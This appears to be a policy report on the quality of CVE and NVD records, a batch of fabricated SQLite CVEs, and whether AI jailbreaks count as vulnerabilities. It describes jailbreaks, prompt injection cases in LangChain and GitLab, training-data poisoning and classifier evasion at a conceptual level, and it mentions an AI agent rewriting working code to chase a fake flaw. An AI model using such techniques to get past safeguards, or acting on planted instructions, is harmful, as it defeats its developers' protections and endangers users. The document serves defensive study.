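On 12 August 2026 NIST published a request for information on modernising the NVD, with comments due by 13 October. According to the disclose.io post, NIST asked which tasks AI could take over and which need human review. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) says that NIST also asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment shaped by AI. One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to the CVE system.

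NIST had started developing changes to the NVD before the comments came in. In NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, Booth and Jon Boyens describe V-etalon, an AI enrichment tool that NIST plans to release on GitHub, and a revision of the CPE naming scheme. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a 17 September session on using AI agents to enrich NVD records, including early results.

The disclose.io post warns that an AI system could produce wrong product names and version ranges at scale, which scanners would then treat as fact. It calls for published error rates and for labels that separate AI-generated data from human-reviewed data. It also notes that attackers can influence the text of CVE descriptions, so the NVD could become a target for prompt injection.

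## What do short records leave out, and how often are they wrong?

A CVE record can omit information its reader needs or state something false. The Log4Shell record does both, since it doesn't explain how to reproduce the flaw and contradicts itself about version 2.15.0. Adding text can fix an omission but not an error, so the two defects need different remedies.

The CVE Program expects readers to follow a record's links, so a missing detail does the most harm when the linked pages also omit it. The best evidence on omissions therefore comes from people who read the linked pages and tried to use the information.

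### Reproducing 368 reported flaws

Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to reproduce 368 publicly reported flaws by making each one occur on a test machine. Developers usually have to reproduce a flaw before they can repair it, and security firms do so to judge the danger to their customers.

Mu and colleagues randomly sampled 300 CVE records from 2001 to 2017 and kept the 291 for which they could get the program's source code. They added 77 flaws without CVE numbers from ExploitDB, an archive of public attack code. All 368 were memory errors in Linux software, which are severe flaws that let an attacker crash or break into a program by tampering with its memory.

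Five experienced analysts did the work. Mu and colleagues let them use only the information in the reports, so that the results would reflect the quality of the reports and not the analysts' skill. If a report omitted something routine, the analysts used a standard default, such as a Linux release from the year of the report. But an attempt counted as a failure if no source gave the affected version or a proof of concept, meaning a file, command or short program that triggers the flaw.

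| What the analysts could read | Flaws covered | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityTracker only | 89 | 4 (4%) |
| Red Hat Bugzilla only | 195 | 19 (10%) |
| SecurityFocus only | 256 | 32 (13%) |
| ExploitDB only | 156 | 46 (29%) |
| Openwall mailing lists only | 153 | 67 (44%) |
| All five of these sites | 287 | 126 (44%) |
| The CVE record, its links, and the links on those pages | 291 | 182 (63%) |
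| Reports of flaws without a CVE number | 77 | 20 (26%) |

The first five rows are the websites that the records cited most. SecurityFocus covered the most flaws but mainly summarised them, which helped little. The analysts needed 4,694 pages instead of 849 to raise the number of flaws they reproduced from 126 to 182, and most of those pages were unstructured text such as blog posts. Including flaws without CVE numbers, they reproduced 202 of the 368, or 55%, in about 1,600 hours.

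Mu and colleagues then compared what was still missing, after all this reading, in the successful and failed cases.

| Missing from every source | 202 successes | 166 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 0 | 43 (26%) |
| How to use the proof of concept | 14 (7%) | 83 (50%) |
| Operating system | 35 (17%) | 49 (30%) |
| How to tell that the flaw had occurred | 45 (22%) | 87 (52%) |
| Configuration of the software | 190 (94%) | 133 (80%) |
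| Installation options | 195 (97%) | 155 (93%) |

Reporters most often omitted the details that mattered least. Hardly any reports covered installation, but the standard options usually worked. Reporters omitted the proof of concept or how to use it far less often, and an analyst could seldom guess either. They omitted the affected version in only one case.

The analysts spent another 2,000 hours on the failures. They debugged the programs, read and altered source code, tried several operating systems, searched the web and borrowed hints from reports of similar flaws. This raised the total to 353, or 96%. They could usually recover the missing information, but it took about 12 hours for each failed case. In a survey of 43 other security specialists, respondents said they also relied on manual debugging and guesswork.

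These results may not hold for simpler kinds of flaw, and they are old. The analysts could reproduce none of the flaws from 2001–2003 at first, and the success rate generally rose after that. It was highest for 2016–2017, although those records led to fewer pages on average than earlier ones (8.7, compared with as many as 29.4). Mu and colleagues attribute the high rate to a few high-quality reports. They also found that flaws with severity scores above 8 were harder to reproduce from their reports than milder ones.

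### Other missing details

Most records have far fewer links than Log4Shell's, which has 53. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Prediction based on Open Source Intelligence Information Sources* (2022) counted 251,485 links in a subset of NVD records and found a median of two per record. Only one in twenty records had more than eight.

Short records often lack a link to the code change that fixed the flaw. *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?* (2024) looked at flaws for which GitHub's advisory database links to the fix. On average, the NVD had that link for only 30% of them, though the share was higher for recent years. Without the link, a developer who maintains a modified copy of the program has to search for the fix.

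Records may also leave out the conditions an attack requires. SQLite is a database engine built into other programs. According to a page on its website, every past flaw in SQLite requires an attacker who can either run their own database commands or get the program to open a malicious database file. SQLite's developers say that few real applications allow either, though they have an interest in saying so. Someone who reads only that SQLite has a memory error can't tell whether their own application is at risk.

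### Links that die or change

A CVE record is short, so its value depends on linked pages that other people maintain. Mu and colleagues collected 6,044 links for their 291 records, and 22% no longer worked. In a planning document with notes from December 2024, a CVE Program working group reports 593,848 distinct links and says that 30% of records have at least one dead link. When a record has only two links, losing one may remove half the evidence.

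Archiveteam's *CVE References*, a page by volunteers who save websites, lists what can be lost when a record's link stops working: whether a patch exists, how attackers can get around it, and line-by-line analyses of the faulty code. It also says some linked notices are as uninformative as the record itself. The lost material sometimes survives elsewhere. The security mailing list archive at archives.neohapsis.com is dead, but much of its content has moved to another site.

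A link can also stop leading to its original content. In a message to its board, the CVE Program (2017) proposed ways to mark links whose domain had disappeared, but said it did not intend to do "proactive reference maintenance". Someone had recently pointed out that a different organisation had taken over a linked domain. Nozomi Networks' *How the National Vulnerability Database Could Be Abused to Spread Malware* later found that anyone could register about 337 of the domains that NVD records link to, or roughly 2.5%. An attacker could buy one and put malware where a patch used to be. About $1,700 would have bought 55% of them. Nozomi, a security company, doesn't report that anyone has done this. Most of the domains had expired over a decade earlier. The NVD now has a label, "URL Repurposed", for links that may no longer lead to the original content.

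The CVE Program is testing an archive of the pages its records link to. According to a description of the pilot, some links stop working soon after publication, in some cases because of a deliberate decision. The working group proposed saving each linked page when the record appears and again after 3, 10 and 90 days. It estimated that one method would cost about $238 a month, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. In October 2025 the archive was still a prototype, with wider testing due to begin around January 2026.

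### Affected versions

Administrators use the list of affected versions to decide whether to act. In *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked how often the NVD's list agreed with the descriptions and reports it should reflect. They built a program, VIEM, that extracts the names and versions of vulnerable software from ordinary prose. In a test on reports that people had labelled, 94% of what it extracted was correct, and it found 99% of what it should have.

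Dong and colleagues ran VIEM on the descriptions for 78,296 CVE numbers and on 70,569 reports from five websites, covering 20 years. About 60% of these texts listed exactly the same versions as the NVD. In another 30%, one list contained all the versions in the other plus some extra. In the remaining 10%, each list included versions that the other lacked. When the NVD's list differed, it was about as likely to be too short as too long.

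A mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong. Some mismatches were typing errors, such as a report that listed version 0.6.8 of the VLC media player where the NVD and CVE listed 0.8.6. To check less obvious cases, Dong and colleagues randomly picked seven flaws whose sources disagreed and tested 185 versions of the affected programs by hand, which took three researchers four months. They found 64 vulnerable versions, including 12 that no report or database had mentioned.

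| Flaw | Versions the NVD listed | Versions that proved vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2008-2950 in Poppler | 34 | 16, all on the NVD's list |
| CVE-2009-5018 in gif2png | 36 | 13, of which the NVD had missed 3 |
| CVE-2015-7805 in libsndfile | 1 | 11, of which the NVD had missed 10 |
| CVE-2016-9556 in ImageMagick | 1 | 7, none of them on the NVD's list |

The three versions of gif2png that the NVD missed were newer than any on its list, so a user who updated to one of them would have thought the problem was solved. All seven flaws came from known mismatches, so they can't be used to estimate the NVD's overall error rate. But they show that comparing sources can't replace testing. When Dong and colleagues counted only the versions that most sources agreed on, they removed some false entries but missed more vulnerable versions. Counting every version that any source named caught more vulnerable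 versions but also included more safe ones.

They also looked at the history of 5,000 inconsistent NVD records. NIST had never updated 66% of them, and for most of those, at least one outside report was already online when NIST created the record. Delay therefore can't fully explain the inconsistencies, because the analysts had missed or disregarded available information.

*Cleaning the NVD* (Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which about a quarter of the records for Google's Chrome browser listed the wrong version.

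### Product names, weakness types and severity scores

*Vulnerability Aspects Extraction and Discrepancies Detection across Heterogeneous Threat Intelligence* compared the NVD with three other collections of reports, IBM X-Force, ExploitDB and Openwall. Their entries for the same flaw often differed on the product, version, component, type, root cause, attack method or impact. Anwar and colleagues found inconsistent product names within the NVD itself. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. Customers then get false alarms, which staff have to sort out by hand.

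*Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compared the weakness types recorded in the NVD with those in the database of Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux. The type was missing from 25% of the NVD's records and 42% of Red Hat's. Where both gave a type, the types differed for 44% of flaws. Some of these differences may not be errors, because CWE types form a hierarchy. For CVE-2023-38545, the NVD chose the type for writing outside the memory a program has set aside, while Red Hat chose a broader type that includes it. Both are defensible, but counting flaws by type would give different totals for the two databases.

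Severity scores also depend on who assigns them, as the Office of Inspector General's paired scorers showed. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025) cites a large survey by other researchers that also found widespread inconsistency in CVSS scoring. A longer description might reduce disagreement over both scores and weakness types by settling the facts, but it wouldn't end the disagreement, because people also interpret the criteria differently.

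### Have the records improved?

Some older trends are encouraging. Dong and colleagues found that agreement between the NVD and other sources declined slightly over 20 years but began to recover after 2016. Mu and colleagues had more success reproducing recent flaws, and links to fixes became more common.

More recent evidence mainly concerns how complete records are. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) reports figures from Jerry Gamblin, who runs a website that grades CNAs on completeness. In October 2025, over 85% of CNAs supplied full severity scores and weakness types, but fewer supplied product identifiers and links to patches. Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security pointed out at the same workshop that a complete record isn't necessarily useful. A CNA can fill in every field and still get the versions wrong. Participants ranked data quality and accuracy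 as the programme's biggest problem, ahead of funding. They described the affected-products field as perhaps the most important and the most misunderstood.

*Never Emitted* (September 2026) examined 303 records that correspond to GitHub advisories. In 249 of them, the field for how the flaw was discovered contained "unknown", although the linked advisory often named the person who reported the flaw. The CVE Program's service had no record for six numbers that appeared in published advisories.

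CVE records have probably become more complete, at least for scores and weakness types, but there is much less evidence that they have become more accurate. The recovery Dong and colleagues saw covers only the years to 2018, and the newer figures measure whether fields are filled in, not whether the entries are correct.

### Numbers for flaws that maintainers reject

CNAs also assign CVE numbers to things that the software's own developers don't accept as flaws. Schloegel and colleagues collected 1,803 CVE numbers that researchers had presented as their own discoveries in 304 papers at the four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. For each number, at least two specialists looked up how the developers had responded.

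The developers had fixed or confirmed 66%. The other 34% had no public confirmation, but that includes 274 numbers (15%) that were still reserved. Developers had openly rejected 52 (3%). The outcome of another 161 was unclear from public information, and MITRE had published 142 of those.

Among CNAs that number only flaws in their own products, 3 of 505 assignments met with opposition. The rate was eight times as high, at 49 of 1,024, among CNAs such as MITRE that also number flaws in other people's products. Schloegel and colleagues attribute the difference to companies normally verifying flaws in their own products before numbering them. They acknowledge that a company can also protect its reputation by refusing to number a real flaw, which their method would not detect.

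In one rejected case, CVE-2020-28435, the reporter complained that a function in a video library passes commands to the computer's operating system, which is what the function is meant to do. In another, CVE-2021-29060, a maintainer fixed a problem and announced that it would not get a CVE number, but it got one anyway.

Researchers have a reason to collect CVE numbers. Schloegel and colleagues surveyed 103 authors and reviewers and found an explicit preference for papers that report them. SQLite's developers complain that some hackers earn rewards based on the number and severity of the CVEs they obtain.

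The programme's rejected records are a poor measure of such mistakes, because CNAs must also reject numbers they never use. Of 276,123 numbers for the years to 2024, the programme had rejected 14,609, or 5%, but many of these were never attached to a false claim. It had marked 1,280 as disputed.

### Fifty-four invented flaws

In late July 2026, an unknown person posted more than 50 security advisories in a new GitHub repository and requested CVE numbers for them. Many were about SQLite, and others were about libraw, which reads photo files, and an audio library for small devices. MITRE had published some of the records by the time people began to notice that something was wrong.

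Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reported an investigation by the security company JFrog on 30 July. JFrog judged 54 of 55 advisories from the repository to be completely fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its record included unverified details.

JFrog examined six of the SQLite records closely. Its researchers downloaded the source code of the versions that the advisories named, built them in isolated environments with a tool that detects memory errors, and ran the supplied proofs of concept. None caused a crash. Some were valid commands that ran normally, and others were so malformed that SQLite rejected them. The advisories also contradicted the code:

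- CVE-2026-51302 blamed a function that didn't exist in the named version. SQLite's developers added it in 2025.
- CVE-2026-51296 cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in the named version.
- CVE-2026-51303 credited a later release with a repair, but that release hadn't changed the file in question.

The contradictions with the source code are conclusive evidence against the advisories. JFrog also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged them, but this is weaker evidence because AI tools also find and describe real flaws.

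Nobody had to defeat any safeguard to get these records published. According to Berger, MITRE's public request form doesn't verify who is asking, and requesters can propose their own severity score. No step requires a working proof of concept. The records linked to supporting pages, as the programme requires, but the links led to the requester's own repository. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that CNAs that assign CVE numbers for other people's software mostly work on an "honor system", trusting requesters because they lack the money, the software or the technical details to check.

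The records then gained credibility as they spread. The NVD showed three of the six SQLite flaws as critical, with scores up to 9.8, and CISA agreed. Red Hat gave one of these nonexistent flaws the maximum score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later. Berger blames NIST for no longer analysing every record in depth. That explanation is only partly convincing, because several of the fake records did have scores and product names in the NVD. NVD analysts don't normally reproduce flaws, so they might have missed the fakes even with full staffing.

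On the morning of 28 July, Red Hat's Nair (2026), in *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, passed one of the reports to the volunteers and staff who maintain SQLite for Fedora, a free version of Linux. Less than five hours later, Petr Khartskhaev closed the case as "not a bug". Khartskhaev's simple check had shown that the code in question wasn't in the named version, that the newer code contained no such error, and that the proof of concept didn't work.

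A CNA could automate part of this by fetching the named version and checking that the function and line numbers exist. That would have stopped at least some of these records, but a more careful forger would cite real code. To catch that, somebody would have to run the proof of concept or ask the developers. Hipp (2026), who leads the SQLite project, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the project. Another participant in the same discussion argues that the programme's rules required MITRE to do so, because it had assigned these numbers as an ordinary CNA.

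MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, three days after Khartskhaev's reply. Hipp complained that MITRE accepts a record without validation but demands a lot of validation before removing one, and he credited the removal to pressure from others. One remedy would be for SQLite to become a CNA and number its own flaws, as several large open-source projects have done. When someone suggested this, Hipp looked at the procedure and declined, saying he already had "enough process".

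Fifty-four records are about 0.05% of the roughly 109,000 published in 2026, but JFrog investigated only one repository, so the total number of fakes is unknown. Even a few fakes can waste much time, because many companies automatically open an urgent repair job for any critical flaw. Berger adds that an AI agent given such a job might look for the faulty function, fail to find it, and change working code instead.

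### In defence of short records

The fake SQLite records named functions, lines and versions and came with proofs of concept. This detail made them look credible, but it also made them easy to refute. If they had only warned of an unspecified memory error, Khartskhaev would have had much less to check. A jailbreak record that withheld the prompt would also give a reviewer much less to check.

Even a bad record gives people a shared name. Red Hat, JFrog and Fedora could tell they were investigating the same claim because it had a number, and MITRE could use that number to withdraw it. Heartbleed's number appears in 51 of the conference papers that Schloegel and colleagues searched, so a reader can connect those papers without relying on the record's description.

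A short record is also quicker to write and gives attackers less help while users are still installing the fix. At the October 2025 workshop, participants worried that even naming the exact weakness type might help someone exploit a flaw. Archiveteam, by contrast, argues that full openness about software flaws benefits society overall. These positions conflict less once most users have installed the fix, and a CNA can then add details to the record.

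Stig Palmquist, who works with the maintainers of Perl software, told the July 2026 forum that long AI-generated reports can make real findings harder to assess. Palmquist wanted reports to include only what is needed to understand and reproduce the problem. The working group on dead links considered whether records should hold enough information to stand alone, but thought that copying in everything from the linked pages might be impractical.

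Some of the defects in this section occur because CVE records are short. A record may leave out the conditions for an attack, which an extra sentence could often supply, and a dead link can do so much damage because the record itself contains little detail. The reproduction failures have a different cause, since the analysts read all the linked reports and still lacked what they needed. Mu and colleagues suggest requiring reporters to fill in a few essential fields, which would improve the reports even if CVE records stayed as short as they are.

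Records list the wrong versions, or describe flaws that are later rejected or were invented, mainly because someone accepted or copied information that nobody had tested. Requiring longer records would not prevent these errors, and would give an AI tool more fields to fill with plausible falsehoods. To prevent them, someone needs access to the affected version and time to test the claim on it. Dong and colleagues took four months to do this thoroughly for seven flaws, even though they could still obtain the old versions.

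## Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

The CVE definition of a vulnerability doesn't mention jailbreaks, so each CNA decides whether a jailbreak meets it. Most AI companies that have taken a position say that jailbreaks are out of scope. Their reasons concern either the definition or whether a CVE number would help anybody.

### The definition, clause by clause

Suppose a developer has trained a hosted assistant to refuse requests for ransomware, and a user finds a wording that gets it to comply. To meet the first half of the definition, a product must have a weakness that someone can exploit, and exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

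The assistant is a product, and the CVE Program has a label for products that exist only as hosted services. The assistant also has something like a weakness, since it grants a reworded version of a request it refused. The user exploited this to get the ransomware.

The harm from a jailbreak is harder to fit into the definition of a vulnerability. The user has only received text that the developer didn't want to provide, without reading private data, altering anyone's files or taking the assistant offline. The victim will be whoever the user attacks with that text. A CNA could call the jailbreak a loss of integrity, because the assistant no longer behaves as its developer intended, but then almost any malfunction would qualify. Some jailbreaks do cause harm that fits the definition, such as one that gets a model to repeat personal details from its training data.

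The second half of the definition covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The ransomware jailbreak qualifies if the developer's ban on writing ransomware is a security policy. There is a good argument that it is, because the ban limits what an authorised user can do with the system, as file permissions do. But developers and operators set many rules for their models, and few people would call the school's ban on finished homework answers a security policy. A CNA would have to decide which rules count as security policies.

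The August 2026 advice against numbering bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detectors is a further obstacle, since it seems to exclude a safeguard classifier that misjudges a cleverly worded request. A coding error that made the classifier skip some requests could still get a number, because it would be a specific implementation flaw. The advice is harder to apply to a model's own refusals, because they are part of how the product behaves and not an added detector.

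### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposed CVEs for models have the wrong target. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software for running models, sorts these proposals into three groups. Some describe flaws in the software that loads or serves a model, such as careless handling of user sessions. Others describe supply-chain problems, such as weights that someone has tampered with. The rest describe statistical behaviour common to models, including susceptibility to hostile inputs.

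NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries through a website and extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website that passed on the queries. In the same way, NVIDIA argues, a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", and the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile input. It would put two questions to anyone who proposes a CVE for a model:

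1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific enough to this model that a number would help users find and fix it, or does it only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no.

The first "no" depends on a narrow view of what a model is for. A program with a buffer overflow runs exactly the instructions its developer wrote, just as a model does the arithmetic its weights specify, but the overflow still counts as a vulnerability because the developer intended something else. Likewise, a developer who trains a model to refuse ransomware requests intends it to refuse them. This also weakens the comparison with databases. Nobody expects a database to judge the purpose of a query, so the website has to do the screening, whereas AI developers build some of the screening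 into the model. NVIDIA also paraphrases only the first half of the CVE definition, and a jailbreak is more likely to meet the second.

The second question raises a better objection. If one trick works on every model, an entry in a list of weakness types would be more useful to readers than a separate record for each model. But some jailbreaks may depend on a quirk of one model, and for those the answer could be yes.

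NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. An attacker who slips malicious samples into the training data can implant a backdoor that makes an image classifier, for example, mislabel any picture containing a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE number because its weights are a distinct file that people can track, though it thinks that checks on where data and weights come from often handle the problem better. NVIDIA's first argument can't explain this exception, because a poisoned model also applies its parameters as trained. The exception must depend on people being able to identify the faulty file, which they can also do for a jailbreak of an open-weight model.

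Even if NVIDIA is right that the fault lies in the application rather than the model, the distinction may matter little for a hosted chatbot. The same company often trains the model and runs the application, so it would have to respond either way.

### What AI companies accept

OpenAI was a CNA for its own products before it joined the 2026 pilot. In its policy on assigning CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) classes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as "AI model safety vulnerabilities". It does not assign CVE numbers to these and asks people to report them through other channels. It assigns numbers mainly to security flaws in software that it distributes. A finder who disagreed would have to use the CVE Program's dispute process.

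OpenAI's position is common. Piao, Li and Woods (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists and collected every policy they could find on disclosure or bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). They found no way to report a flaw to 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

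| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data, such as another customer's | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 3 of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. The sample is tiny, and companies that don't mention jailbreaks might still accept reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. A company can also welcome reports of jailbreaks without thinking they deserve CVE numbers. Anthropic, for example, expanded its bug bounty to cover ways of getting past its safeguards.

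The companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that people can't reproduce consistently. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone flaws that the company can fix directly.

Only Google's first reason is relevant to the CVE definition. It is true of the session, but it doesn't account for the people the user may go on to harm. The other reasons wouldn't rule out a CVE number for ordinary software. A CNA can assign a number to a flaw that has no fix. Some intermittent flaws also get CVE numbers, such as race conditions, in which a program fails only if two operations happen to coincide.

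Piao and colleagues noticed that companies were most willing to accept a flaw if its name referred to the security goal it violated, such as control over access to data. They were less willing if the name referred to a technique, such as jailbreaking, or to a consequence outside traditional security, such as a false answer. Someone who used a jailbreak to read another customer's data might therefore do better to report it as a data leak.

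Piao and colleagues suggest that the new element may be what people expect of the product. People don't expect a spelling checker to refuse to correct abusive messages, but many expect an AI model to refuse to write them. If refusing is part of the product's security, a jailbreak is a vulnerability. If refusing is more like good manners, a jailbreak is a product failure but not a vulnerability. AI developers have encouraged people to see refusals as part of security by building classifiers and private reporting channels to protect at least those that concern serious harm.

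### A thought experiment from 2020

The dispute predates today's chatbots. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. All four worked at Carnegie Mellon University, two of them at its CERT Coordination Center, which is a CNA. They considered numbering first an algorithm and then a trained model.

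The example for the algorithm was a warning that the CERT Coordination Center had published under its own number, VU#425163. It concerned gradient descent, the standard way to train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Attackers can craft inputs that make a classifier trained this way give whatever answer they want.

Spring and colleagues checked gradient descent against each of the CVE rules of the time. If a product's owner acknowledged a vulnerability, other CNAs had to accept it, but nobody owns gradient descent. A breach of the product's security policy should also count, and they thought an acceptable error rate might serve as such a policy. Because there was no known way to use gradient descent securely, the rule for faulty specifications required a single CVE number covering every system trained with it. They concluded that the flaw seemed to deserve a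 CVE number under a literal reading of the rules.

Several of the authors and their fellow analysts still disagreed with that result and preferred to treat the flaw as a type of weakness, for three reasons. The algorithm had no owner who could repair it. Models trained with it are not all equally exposed to input from attackers. Many organisations have to promptly fix any flaw that has a CVE number, but for this one they could only add layers of defence around the model.

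This last reason applies to jailbreaks too. US government rules may require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities. According to Spring and colleagues, people usually take this to mean those in the NVD, which lists only flaws with CVE numbers. CVE's founders intended a number to be only a name, but many users now treat it as an instruction to fix the flaw. Numbering a jailbreak that can't be fully fixed could therefore create a duty that nobody can fulfil.

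Spring and colleagues' example for the trained model was a T-shirt on which other researchers had printed a pattern that stopped two image-recognition models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the wearer. Spring and colleagues called their imaginary record for it "CVE-tee". They had little doubt that a trained model is a product, since it has a defined version and may stay in use for years.

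They expected a CVE number for a particular model to lead to more useful advice than one for an algorithm. A site that relied on one of these models could switch to infrared cameras, for example, or make everyone wear a uniform. But every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every new model would come with open CVE numbers. Researchers might also stop sharing their models if they saw a number as a black mark.

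Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred such records a year. That would be few compared with today's CVE list, but they made the estimate before large numbers of people began trying to jailbreak chatbots. They didn't recommend for or against numbering, but they thought CVE numbers could start a useful conversation between machine-learning researchers, who usually published attacks without warning anyone, and security staff, who expected advance notice.

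### Red Hat's proposal

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), whose five authors have Red Hat email addresses, proposes a way to bring some model flaws into CVE. The finder would report the flaw privately to the model's provider, which would assign a CVE number if it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and agrees that the flaw is a security issue. If the provider refuses, the finder could make a formal request to the CVE Program.

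This is close to what the programme does for other software, so the accompanying definition matters more. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define an AI security vulnerability as an exploitable flaw in an AI system that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. They chose "system" over "model" because the harm depends on how people use the model. For example, a model's ability to produce unsafe images doesn't matter in an application that never asks it for images.

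They interpret confidentiality unusually broadly: a model breaches it by revealing anything its documentation says it should not. They explicitly include information that could cause widespread damage and is not generally available on the internet. A jailbreak that extracted little-known instructions for a dangerous weapon would therefore count as a vulnerability, but one that extracted the contents of a chemistry textbook would not.

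Sidhpurwala and colleagues would class other unwanted behaviour as a "safety hazard", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. They would handle these hazards, which include harmful content and biased decisions, through a separate process. They argue that judgements about hazards vary between cultures and change over time, whereas a security flaw is present from the start, even if nobody has found it yet.

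Under this proposal, many jailbreaks would be hazards and get no CVE number. The distinction would also be hard to apply, because a CNA would have to judge both how dangerous an answer is and how easily people could find it elsewhere. The same jailbreak might be a vulnerability or a hazard depending on the question it is used for.

According to StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, CISA has also recommended that AI engineers use something like the CVE system for flaws in models. The episode calls this "a pretty bad recommendation", on the grounds that CVE records already create a lot of noise and that AI systems don't give the same output every time.

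### The CVE Program's own working group

The CVE Program has had its own AI Working Group since 2024. It began as a few extra meetings, while the CNAs of last resort kept getting similar questions about AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August list four topics that the group was considering. It had no trouble with ordinary flaws in AI tools, but the other three raised harder questions:

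- Is it a vulnerability if an AI product gives poor answers?
- Is it one if someone uses a model trained on medical conditions for business, and it does badly?
- How should a record give the version of a service that may change more than once a day?

By December the group had 30 members and had written a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. One board member warned that outside organisations might decide CVE's scope in AI if the programme didn't set clear limits soon. The survey asked members whether flaws in specific cases should get CVE numbers, and it produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January.

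The group then drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI features, and proposed tags to mark AI-related CVE records. It presented the draft to the CVE Board in October 2025. The draft covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, and the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. This is close to NVIDIA's view, though it allows for exceptions.

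In *No CVE, no problem?*, a post on a security company's blog, Keller describes one of the group's early conclusions. A prompt injection that only gets past a detector should generally not get a CVE number, but one that produces a familiar security problem, such as exposing personal data, can get one. The programme's August 2026 advice on imperfect detection techniques is similar.

### Where the line falls in practice

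CNAs have already assigned CVE IDs to several flaws involving AI models, some caused by the surrounding software and others at least partly by the model.

**CVE-2019-20634** concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which filtered email with a machine-learning model and wrote the model's scores into message headers. Attackers could use these scores to train a copy of the model, then use the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that would get better scores. The attack relied on flaws in both the software, which disclosed the scores, and the model, which misjudged the emails. This is the closest of the three cases to a jailbreak, because the attacker gets past a safeguard by choosing the right words. Under the August 2026 advice, a CNA might assign a CVE ID to the disclosure of the scores, but probably not to the evasion alone.

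CVE-2023-29374 concerns LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. One of its features answered mathematical questions by having a model write Python code, which LangChain then ran. Anyone who could influence the model's input could use this to run code of their choosing. The fault was in LangChain, which ran the model's output without adequate restrictions, though a model more resistant to malicious instructions would have made the attack harder.

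**CVE-2024-3303** concerns GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue (a ticket describing a bug or task). CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a vulnerability database in Luxembourg, shows that the record lists three ranges of affected versions and includes advice to upgrade, but doesn't name the model. Both linked pages require permission to open, so most people can't find out how the attack worked.

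GitLab classified this flaw as CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's instructions. By that definition, the fault lies in how GitLab built its prompts. The model contributed by following the wrong instructions, but GitLab could fix the flaw in its own software.

CIRCL records that Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024, and that an AI working group helped refine it. An older type, CWE-1039, covers automated recognition systems that mishandle deliberately altered inputs, such as the T-shirt. According to Cisco, CWE's maintainers have also added AI examples to long-established types, including SQL injection and code injection. CWE-1427 could describe a jailbreak in which a user's text overrides the system prompt. It fits less well if the model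 correctly identifies the request as the user's but makes an exception in response to persuasion.

These cases seem to support NVIDIA's position, but a flaw in Apple's Face ID doesn't. A three-dimensional model of a phone owner's head might have unlocked the phone. Spring and colleagues point out that Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The flaw was in the AI model, yet it still got a number, CVE-2019-8760. It fit easily into CVE because Face ID exists to keep strangers out and Apple could deliver the new model in a numbered version of its operating system.

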